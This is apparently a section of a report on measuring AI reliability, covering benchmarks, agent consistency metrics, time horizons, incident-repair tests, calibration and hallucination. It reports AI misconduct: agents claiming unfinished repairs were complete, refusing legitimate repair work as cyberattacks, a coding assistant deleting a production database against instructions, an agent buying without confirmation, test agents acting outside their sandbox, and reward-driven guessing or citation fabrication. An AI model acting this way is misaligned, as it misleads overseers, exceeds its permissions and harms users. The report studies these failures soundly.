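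Transcripts show where the information got lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of cases, well below their scores when tested without users. One reason was that users left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. More was lost when users wrote down their conclusions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

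Tests without real participants did not predict these results. The models sometimes scored over 80 per cent on medical licensing exam questions about conditions for which the people using them scored under 20 per cent. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time. This was better than real people did, but how often the simulated patients succeeded in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

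The study covered only ten scenarios, and its participants, who were imagining their symptoms, might have tried harder if they had really been ill. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models now have much stronger successors. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. A newer model might ask better questions and so recover some of the missing information. Testing this would still require a trial with real people, since the problem did not show up in the 2024 models' exam scores.

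### Faults in the tests

People write the answer keys for tests, and they make mistakes. If 3 per cent of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect system scores 97 per cent, and a mediocre system can gain points by making the same mistakes as the key. These errors matter most for the low failure rates that high-stakes uses require. If one answer per 1,000 in the key is wrong, a system that fails once in 10,000 cases gets almost the same raw score as one that fails once in a million. Experts can recheck every case in which the system and the key disagree, but that won't reveal the cases in which both give the same wrong answer.

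A score can also be too high because the system has seen the questions before. Esposito and Zhang (2026) explain in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper on how AI tests lose their value, that developers train language models on large amounts of web text, which may include published tests. The model may then remember an answer without being able to solve similar problems. This is an especially direct violation of the basic assumption, because the model has already seen the test cases but will face new ones in use.

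Programming tests are graded by software instead of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The AI system writes a change to the code, and an automated grader runs tests on it. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether each came from a person or an AI.

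METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other code or didn't fix the original problem. To allow for disagreements between reviewers, METR also included human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of those. After adjustment for this, their acceptance rate for the AI's work was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

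METR doesn't conclude that the systems were incapable of better work. They had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and try again, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. How many of the rejected changes count as failures also depends on how failure is defined. Untidy code may not bother someone who only needs the program to work, but it will bother a maintainer who has to look after it for years.

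Automated tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of coding benchmarks, explains that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that is equally correct. METR looked for this in 27 problems and found that the grader had rejected valid changes for only one, but the sample is too small to show how common the fault is across the benchmark. Because tests can reject correct work, a low score, like a high one, needs checking against the judgement of people who know the job.

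## How reliable AI agents are when measured

An agent's test score usually comes from a single attempt at each task, so it can't show whether the agent would succeed again. This matters because an agent that changes bookings or edits a database may act before anyone has checked its work. Some researchers now run every task several times, reword the instructions, deliberately make the agent's tools fail, and ask the agent how confident it is.

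### Succeeding every time

The simplest measure of repeated success is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. If an agent's success rate on a task is *p* and the attempts are independent, pass^k is *p*^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k. Researchers average either figure over all the tasks in a test.

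Two agents with the same accuracy can get very different results:

| | Agent A: 80% chance on every task | Agent B: always solves 80% of tasks, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency, the average of (2*p* − 1)² | 0.36 | 1 |

Which agent is more useful depends on whether someone can easily check the results. A programmer with good automated tests would prefer agent A, because five attempts will almost always produce at least one working solution. An airline would probably prefer agent B for refunds, because it can't issue a refund five times and keep the best attempt. Once staff know which requests agent B fails, they can handle those themselves.

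Testing agents only a few times on each task makes them look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of success on every task should have an outcome consistency of 0, but three runs can't split evenly between success and failure. Its measured consistency would average 0.33 with three runs per task and 0.2 with five. Agent A's would average 0.49 with five runs, compared with a true value of 0.36.

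### Twelve metrics and two benchmarks

In the broadest study of this kind, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and people typically get more than 90 per cent of them right. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or pays refunds under the airline's policy, and a program then checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

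The twelve metrics all run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent uses each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
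| | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the standard deviation of cost, time or tool calls divided by the mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool names change |
| | Prompt | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
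| | Discrimination | Probability that a random success has higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, in tasks that have any |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and the Brier score alone represents predictability.

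According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero wherever they could. Results still varied, partly because the load on a provider's servers can change the order of calculations, which affects rounding.

GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. For the fault tests, a program injected time-outs, server errors and similar faults into a fifth of tool calls. For the environment tests, it renamed fields and changed the format of dates and times. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records of each run for broken rules, such as a refund larger than the fare or a skipped identity check.

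### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. Readers can check this for individual models on their online dashboard. The figures below are from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| τ-bench, 26 airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
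|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Accuracy almost quadrupled while outcome consistency barely rose. The dashboard's percentages fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five. A score of 79.5 per cent matches 62 successes in 78 attempts, but no number of successes in 130 attempts gives that figure. With three runs, the consistency scores imply that Claude 3 Haiku had both successes and failures on 7 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 6 and GPT-5.5 on 5. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance.

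A customer would still notice a big improvement. The same arithmetic shows that Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in all three attempts on at most 3 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 12 or 13, and GPT-5.5 on 18 or 19. GPT-5.5's pass^3 was therefore 69 or 73 per cent, while its accuracy was 79.5 per cent. Claude 3 Haiku was nearly as consistent as GPT-5.5 mainly because it failed consistently, so pass^k is a better guide than consistency for someone relying on the agent.

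Consistency was a bigger problem on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists agents with accuracies from 12.9 to 79.2 per cent, and the least and most accurate had the same outcome consistency, 0.84. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.60, which means it got roughly 40 per cent of the questions or more right on some runs and wrong on others. Agents also tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

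Calibration clearly improved, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench. An agent that succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks and reports 70 per cent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing, because its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which cases to check. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated and in some recent models got worse. The most accurate agent on that benchmark had the lowest discrimination of all 15, at 0.57. An airline that wants its agent to pass doubtful cases to staff needs good discrimination, even if the agent's average confidence is accurate.

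Newer models broke rules much less often. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 50 of its 78 attempts, GPT-5.2 in 4 and GPT-5.5 in 5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. At least one of GPT-5.5's violations was high-severity, because the researchers weighted low-severity violations at 0.25, medium at 0.5 and high at 1, and GPT-5.5's averaged 0.6, above the weight of a medium violation.

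### How much weight the scores can bear

Most agents coped almost perfectly with faults, but the test exposed them to few. According to the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault then retries the call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. An agent would therefore encounter an error in only about 2 per cent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only some of the changes an agent meets in use. Rewording the instructions reduced performance more. On GAIA, prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, so one agent lost about a third of its accuracy when requests were rephrased.

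The overall score combines these results, which hides where progress came from. It rose by 0.18 on τ-bench between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, and about five-sixths of that came from predictability. Robustness had little room to improve because Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.98 on it. Predictability also depends on accuracy, although the researchers intended the metrics to be independent of it. An agent that always reports confidence equal to its success rate can't tell its successes from its failures, but it gets a Brier score of 0.95 if it succeeds 95 per cent of the time and 0.79 if it succeeds 70 per cent of the time.

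The study's other stated limitations include testing only one agent design (the software that connects the model to its tools) per benchmark. Another design might behave quite differently. The study also used a language model to judge whether agents broke rules. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Benchmark errors also affected the results. Restricting τ-bench to the 26 checked tasks improved the agents' calibration, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is rightly confident look overconfident.

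An earlier version of the study, with 14 models, miscalculated outcome consistency. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a summary of that version, reported "only modest reliability gains". The corrected version, with 15 models, reaches much the same conclusion.

None of the twelve scores is a failure rate, and an overall reliability of 0.89 is not a probability. Rabanser and colleagues point out that researchers have not yet settled the definition of failure, the pattern of use or the operating conditions for general-purpose agents. A company that uses an agent for one narrow job could settle all three itself, then run its own tasks many times and report pass^k.

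### How long a task an agent can finish

The tasks in these benchmarks are mostly short. METR studies how success declines as tasks get longer, measuring a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It fits a curve to an agent's results to estimate the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which is called the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

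A 50 per cent success rate is far too low for most uses, so METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes.

The gap would be much smaller if agents failed at a constant rate, as in the earlier calculation for tasks with many steps. The probability of completing a task of length *t* would then be

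*P*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32*h*. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27.

If the failure rate were constant, the agent would have a 6 per cent chance of failing a 27-minute task, but the measured figure is 20 per cent. The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. If 15 per cent of short tasks contained something the agent couldn't do, and it failed at a constant rate on the rest, it would succeed on about 80 per cent of 27-minute tasks. This variation in difficulty would also make the agent better at very long tasks than a constant rate predicts, because some long tasks contain nothing it finds hard.

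High-stakes uses need success rates far above 80 per cent, and estimates at those rates depend heavily on the choice of curve. METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length. Extending such a curve through the two measured points gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 99 per cent horizon of about 7 seconds, whereas the constant-rate model gives about 4 minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, and it would be unwise to rely on either.

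The 50 per cent horizon rose quickly in 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January with a revised set of tasks, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It estimated the horizons of Anthropic's next models at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the best agents have reached the limit of what the test can measure at 50 per cent success. A longer 50 per cent horizon also doesn't by itself show how often an agent fails on short, routine work.

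### Repairing live systems

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on repairing online services that had broken down, a job where mistakes are expensive. The researchers built 20 tasks around three working applications, and 13 of the tasks used a workplace chat program modelled on Slack. In each task they introduced one or more faults, such as too low a limit on database connections, and gave the agent an hour and restricted permissions to fix them.

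The grading was unusually thorough. After the agent finished, simulated users kept using the service for three minutes while a program measured its speed and error rate. The program also restarted the affected part or triggered the fault again to see whether the repair lasted, and checked that the agent had made only permitted changes and left protected data intact. The agent passed only if it met all of these requirements.

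Ten models made 3,000 attempts in total. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, passed 64.3 per cent of the time. Across all reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54 per cent, and the two weakest models, Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3, averaged 26 per cent.

Agents often had little trouble finding the fault. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 1,638 of the 2,967 attempts with a usable record they carried out every action in the reference solution. However, 672 of those attempts failed. About half of these failed only because the service had not recovered when grading began, for example because a backlog of unprocessed jobs remained. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, often because the agent made the correct change and then altered it.

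Agents were also poor at recognising unfinished work. On the tasks with several faults, they made only part of the necessary repair in 595 attempts. They declared the job complete in 549 of these, but only 15 of the 595 passed, so an engineer who relied on the agent's report would usually have been wrong to believe that the service was fixed.

Fu and colleagues conclude that agents mainly need to learn when to stop. Agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72 per cent of the time, while those that took ten minutes or more passed 19 per cent. Failing repairs may partly explain the longer times, because an agent that sees its repair isn't working has a reason to continue. But further changes do seem harmful. Among agents that had fully repaired the system, those that then left it alone passed 70 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for those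 that kept changing things.

More reasoning didn't help much. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2 per cent at the lowest setting to 43.8 per cent at the highest, while the average cost per attempt more than doubled. The difference in pass rate could be due to chance.

These pass rates don't show how often agents fail at ordinary maintenance, because the developers designed the tasks to target weaknesses of the leading models. The margins of error are also wide, with only 20 tasks and three attempts at each setting. Some failures had little to do with skill. The researchers counted an attempt as failed if a model repeatedly refused the task as a possible cyberattack, and Muse Spark 1.3 ran out of time because its provider's service was slow. Fu, who works for a company called Abundant AI, and colleagues published no results from human engineers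 for comparison. They do cite a database test, DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of broken databases and the best automated system 17.9 per cent.

A newer model isn't necessarily more dependable, either. *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, an article by Toloka, a company that sells AI training data and evaluations, reports that GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 with the same tasks, tools and settings. It did worse both in single attempts and when it had to succeed repeatedly. Toloka tested the models at different times and can't rule out changes on OpenAI's servers, and some of its estimates are compatible with no difference. Even so, the result supports Pan and colleagues' advice to retest after changing models.

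### Failures in service

Agents and chatbots have also failed in real use. In 2025, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data that a business runs on, despite instructions not to. That year, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City chatbot for business owners advised them to do illegal things.

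In the Air Canada case that Rabanser and colleagues describe, the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, even after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, but the airline refused the refund because its actual policy ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued before a tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked elsewhere. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay damages.

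Other failures developed over long conversations. Soon after Microsoft released a preview of Bing Chat in 2023, users found that it became argumentative or professed feelings for them when they talked to it at length, and in one case it urged a journalist to leave his wife. A test made up of single questions would not have revealed this behavior. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations, which narrowed the system's operating domain.

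Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have revealed the weaknesses behind the Replit, Operator and New York failures before release. For example, a tester could have reworded the instruction not to delete the database and checked whether the agent still obeyed it. This is plausible, but they matched the metrics to failures that were already known and did not test the three products. A few dozen test runs would also probably miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses.

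These incidents show how much an agent's permissions affect the damage it can do, but not how often agents fail, because there are no figures for how much the agents were used. The same mistake does little damage if a person approves each command, or if the agent is working on a copy of the database. But keeping agents separate from real systems can fail even in testing. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had acted on real systems outside the test environment.

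## Whether a system can tell when it is wrong

A system that fails fairly often can still be worth using if its confidence shows which answers to doubt, because people can check those and accept the rest. Most classifiers produce a probability for each possible answer, and language models will state one when asked. These probabilities need both calibration and discrimination to be useful.

### Calibration and discrimination

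As in the tests of agents, a system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is its ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Ties count as half in the discrimination score, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

A system can have either property without the other. Suppose two programs answer the same 100 questions and each gets 80 right:

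| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its 80 right answers | 80% | 99% |
| Confidence in its 20 wrong answers | 80% | 98% |
| Calibrated | Yes | No |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 1 |

Users can correctly predict from Program A's confidence scores that it will make 20 errors, but the scores don't help them find those errors. Program B's scores imply about one error in total, but anyone who rechecked every answer scored below 99 per cent would find all 20.

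The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b of the *N* answers fall into bin *b*. If one bin holds 600 answers with an average confidence of 95 per cent, of which 90 per cent are right, and the only other bin holds 400 with an average confidence of 70 per cent, of which 60 per cent are right, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

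A low expected calibration error (ECE) can hide serious faults. For example, a program might give 91 per cent confidence to 100 answers that are all right, and 99 per cent to another 100, of which 10 are wrong. If all 200 answers are grouped in one bin from 90 to 100 per cent, average confidence and accuracy are both 95 per cent, so the ECE is zero, even though all the errors are among the answers with the higher confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a model could get every question wrong and still have no calibration error if it stated 0 per cent confidence each time.

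Poor calibration is often easy to repair. The National Academies describe Platt scaling, which passes a yes-or-no classifier's probabilities through a curve with two adjustable numbers, and temperature scaling, which does much the same when there are more than two possible answers. Both need little labelled data. A self-driving car could recalibrate its forecasts of other cars' movements as it drives, because it can check each forecast against what happened a few seconds later. But Platt scaling normally leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged, so it could fix program B but would not help program A.

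*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) examined the effect of preference optimisation, a late stage of training that steers a model towards answers that raters prefer, on four families of small open language models. It raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy barely changed. Temperature scaling corrected the overconfidence, leaving both calibration and discrimination about the same as before preference optimisation.

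### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains or hands the case to a person. Suppose a system would make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, 70 of them in the 200 cases where it is least confident. If it hands over those 200 cases, it makes 30 errors in the other 800, and its error rate falls from 10 to 3.75 per cent. Handing over 200 cases at random would remove only about 20 errors and leave the rate at about 10 per cent.

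The gains usually shrink as the system hands over more cases. If the next 200 cases handed over contained 15 errors, the error rate would fall only to 2.5 per cent (15 errors in the remaining 600 cases). The remaining errors are those the system makes with high confidence, and a threshold strict enough to remove them would also remove most of the right answers.

The best threshold depends on the penalty for an error. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and a hand-over scores 0, then an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), so a penalty of 9 points requires a threshold of 90 per cent. A system needs only discrimination to hand over the least confident fifth of cases, but it also needs calibration to apply a fixed threshold such as 90 per cent.

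Moon measured this trade-off on 500 factual questions, using 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon asked each model in a separate chat whether its answer was correct, then recalibrated the resulting probability with labelled questions. The first row and last column of the table follow from the published averages.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Right answers, as a share of all questions |
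|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | about 47% | about 47% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% | about 33% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | about 14% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% | about 4% |

The strictest threshold discarded more than 90 per cent of the right answers, and 11 per cent of the answers it kept were still wrong. Larger models would presumably do better, but a threshold can only select reliable answers if the model produces them.

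### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier:

1. Set aside *n* labelled cases that played no part in training, and choose an acceptable miss rate α.
2. Give each case a score for how badly the classifier did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
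3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, compute the score that each possible label would have if it were correct, and put every label whose score is at or below the threshold into the set.

With 999 cases and α = 0.01, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the 990th score is 0.97, the set for a new scan contains every diagnosis that the classifier gives a probability of at least 3 per cent.

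If the new case comes from the same source as the 999, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. In 990 of those places the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated for this to hold, but a poor one will produce large sets, and a set of 40 possible diagnoses is of little use to a doctor.

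The 99 per cent is also an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. With one particular sample of 999, the true coverage will usually be between 98.3 and 99.5 per cent. Stricter guarantees need more data, because the rank can't exceed *n*. A 99 per cent guarantee requires at least 99 labelled cases, and a miss rate of one in a billion would require at least 999,999,999.

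The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Random draws from one unchanging distribution meet this condition, but distribution shift generally violates it. If a hospital calibrates in January and replaces its scanner in June, the guarantee no longer holds, though the sets may look much the same as before.

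Even when the premise holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all patients. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have an unusual form of the disease. If the sets include the right diagnosis for 85 per cent of this group, they miss it for 75 patients. Overall coverage can still be 99 per cent if the sets miss only 25 of the other 9,500. Calibrating separately for the group would give it its own guarantee, but this requires identifying the group first and having enough labelled cases from it. A random calibration sample of 999 patients would include only about 50 from the group, too few for a 99 per cent guarantee.

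The same problem affects a clinic that acts without further checks whenever the set contains a single diagnosis. If 2,000 of the 10,000 patients have single-diagnosis sets, and all 100 misses are among those patients, their error rate is 5 per cent.

Nobody can list every possible answer to an open question, so language models need a different method. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use the conformal approach to decide whether a model should answer. Their method guarantees both a probability of answering and a probability that an answer is correct. In their experiments, 75 per cent of the answers given were correct, far below what a patient asking about a dose would need.

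### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Distribution shift would do less damage if a system could recognise inputs unlike its training data and hand them over. Many detectors use the network's features, which are the numbers it computes from an input on the way to an answer. These detectors measure how far a new input's features are from those of the training examples and flag the input if the distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold might be set so that only 1 per cent of familiar inputs are flagged.

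A system can't detect that an input is new if its features don't distinguish that input from familiar ones. Suppose a pharmacy's sorting machine uses a network that learned to separate two medicines, one white and one pink. Colour alone was enough to tell them apart, so training didn't require the network to represent the letters stamped on the pills. If a third medicine is also white, its features will be nearly identical to those of the white medicine the network was trained on. A detector that reads only the features can't separate the two, whatever distance measure the engineers choose. The network's confidence doesn't help either, because the network has to divide its probability between the two medicines it was trained on and will put almost all of it on the white one.

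Comparing the raw images would avoid the problem of the missing feature, but changes in lighting or in a pill's position would probably alter more pixels than the stamped letters do. The engineers could instead train the network to read the letters, if they foresaw that a lookalike might arrive. The National Academies call this a key challenge for systems in open environments, because designers struggle to anticipate how novelty will enter. A detector that performs well on the kinds of novelty its developers collected may therefore miss others.

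### Why language models guess

Language models often state made-up facts confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and scoring both reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

The first half of the argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Any model that generates statements can also classify them, by calling a statement valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues test this classifier on an equal mix of true statements and random plausible falsehoods, and prove that

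generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold the classifier uses. If no method could sort the true from the false, a calibrated model will therefore also generate falsehoods. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one.

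For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. The full theorem subtracts some corrections, which matter for small datasets. In the birthday example, the guaranteed minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model is about 8 per cent with a million training examples and 19 per cent with a billion.

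Later training could remove these errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it below an answer containing factual errors.

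Their comparison of two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions shows the effect:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The older model, o4-mini, is more accurate than GPT-5-mini on the ordinary test, although it makes almost four times as many errors. When the models are told that there is no penalty for guessing, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing.

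Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. They tested this with a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers conflict. In the ordinary test, the safeguard reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the questions stated the rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four frontier models at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero.

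### Objections to the incentive account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a language model never chooses between answering and staying silent. It argues that the model only computes the next word, so incentives can change the style of its output but not the need to generate something. A model does only compute the next word, but "I don't know" is also a string of words, and training can make it more probable, as GPT-5-mini's results suggest. Abstention also seems to follow something like confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a rise of 0.1 in GPT-4o's calibrated confidence made it about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain, and confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did.

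Other theorists have proved that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid hallucinating by answering from a fixed database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The two claims are compatible because the proof counts any departure from the correct answer as hallucination, which presumably includes abstaining. The reply matters more for most users, since saying "I don't know" does less harm than inventing a fact.

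A more practical objection is that human raters, like benchmarks, reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people whose ratings guide later training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. New scoring rules on leaderboards would not change that preference.

There is also little direct evidence that rewards cause hallucination. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine and found that the rate of citation fabrication rose from 4.8 per cent before post-training to 56.7 per cent after it. Post-trained models fabricated far more when asked for citations. But Naboulsi's preregistered prediction that the rise would be greatest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest failed. Models that had learned to follow instructions might also invent sources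 when asked for them. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" to be a form of reward hacking, and settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

### Following a stated threshold

Stating the penalty for errors has so far only partly stopped models from guessing, which suggests that not knowing the penalty isn't the only reason they guess. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four scored below the zero they would have gotten by never answering.

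The small models that Moon tested hardly responded to the threshold. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50 to 90 per cent made the rate fall by less than one percentage point, when it should have risen. An evaluator who looked only at the abstention rate could have mistaken the effect of the added line for caution. The threshold made little difference even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was correct, so that the model only had to compare two numbers.

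Training on the rule gave mixed results. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and it then answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5. A version trained with four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. But when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, that version went back to answering 93 per cent of questions at a threshold of 0.75.

In another experiment, Moon trained OLMo 3 to state accurate confidence. Two of the three resulting versions gave a confidence of 29 per cent for about 99 per cent of their answers. Their average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy than before, but their confidence in individual answers, like program A's, was almost no help in finding the errors. The same training worked better on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the failure may be specific to OLMo 3.

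Ordinary software outside the model can apply the threshold instead, as in the selective prediction results above. Raising the threshold then can't make the system answer more questions, but its accuracy still depends on the calibration data. When Moon calibrated the probabilities on one set of trivia questions and applied a threshold of 0.75 to another, the system answered 29 per cent of the questions and scored worse than if it had answered none. Calibration can work with few labelled questions if they are suitable. For OLMo 3 at the same threshold, 200 were enough to beat never answering, but 100 were not.

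## How much human review adds

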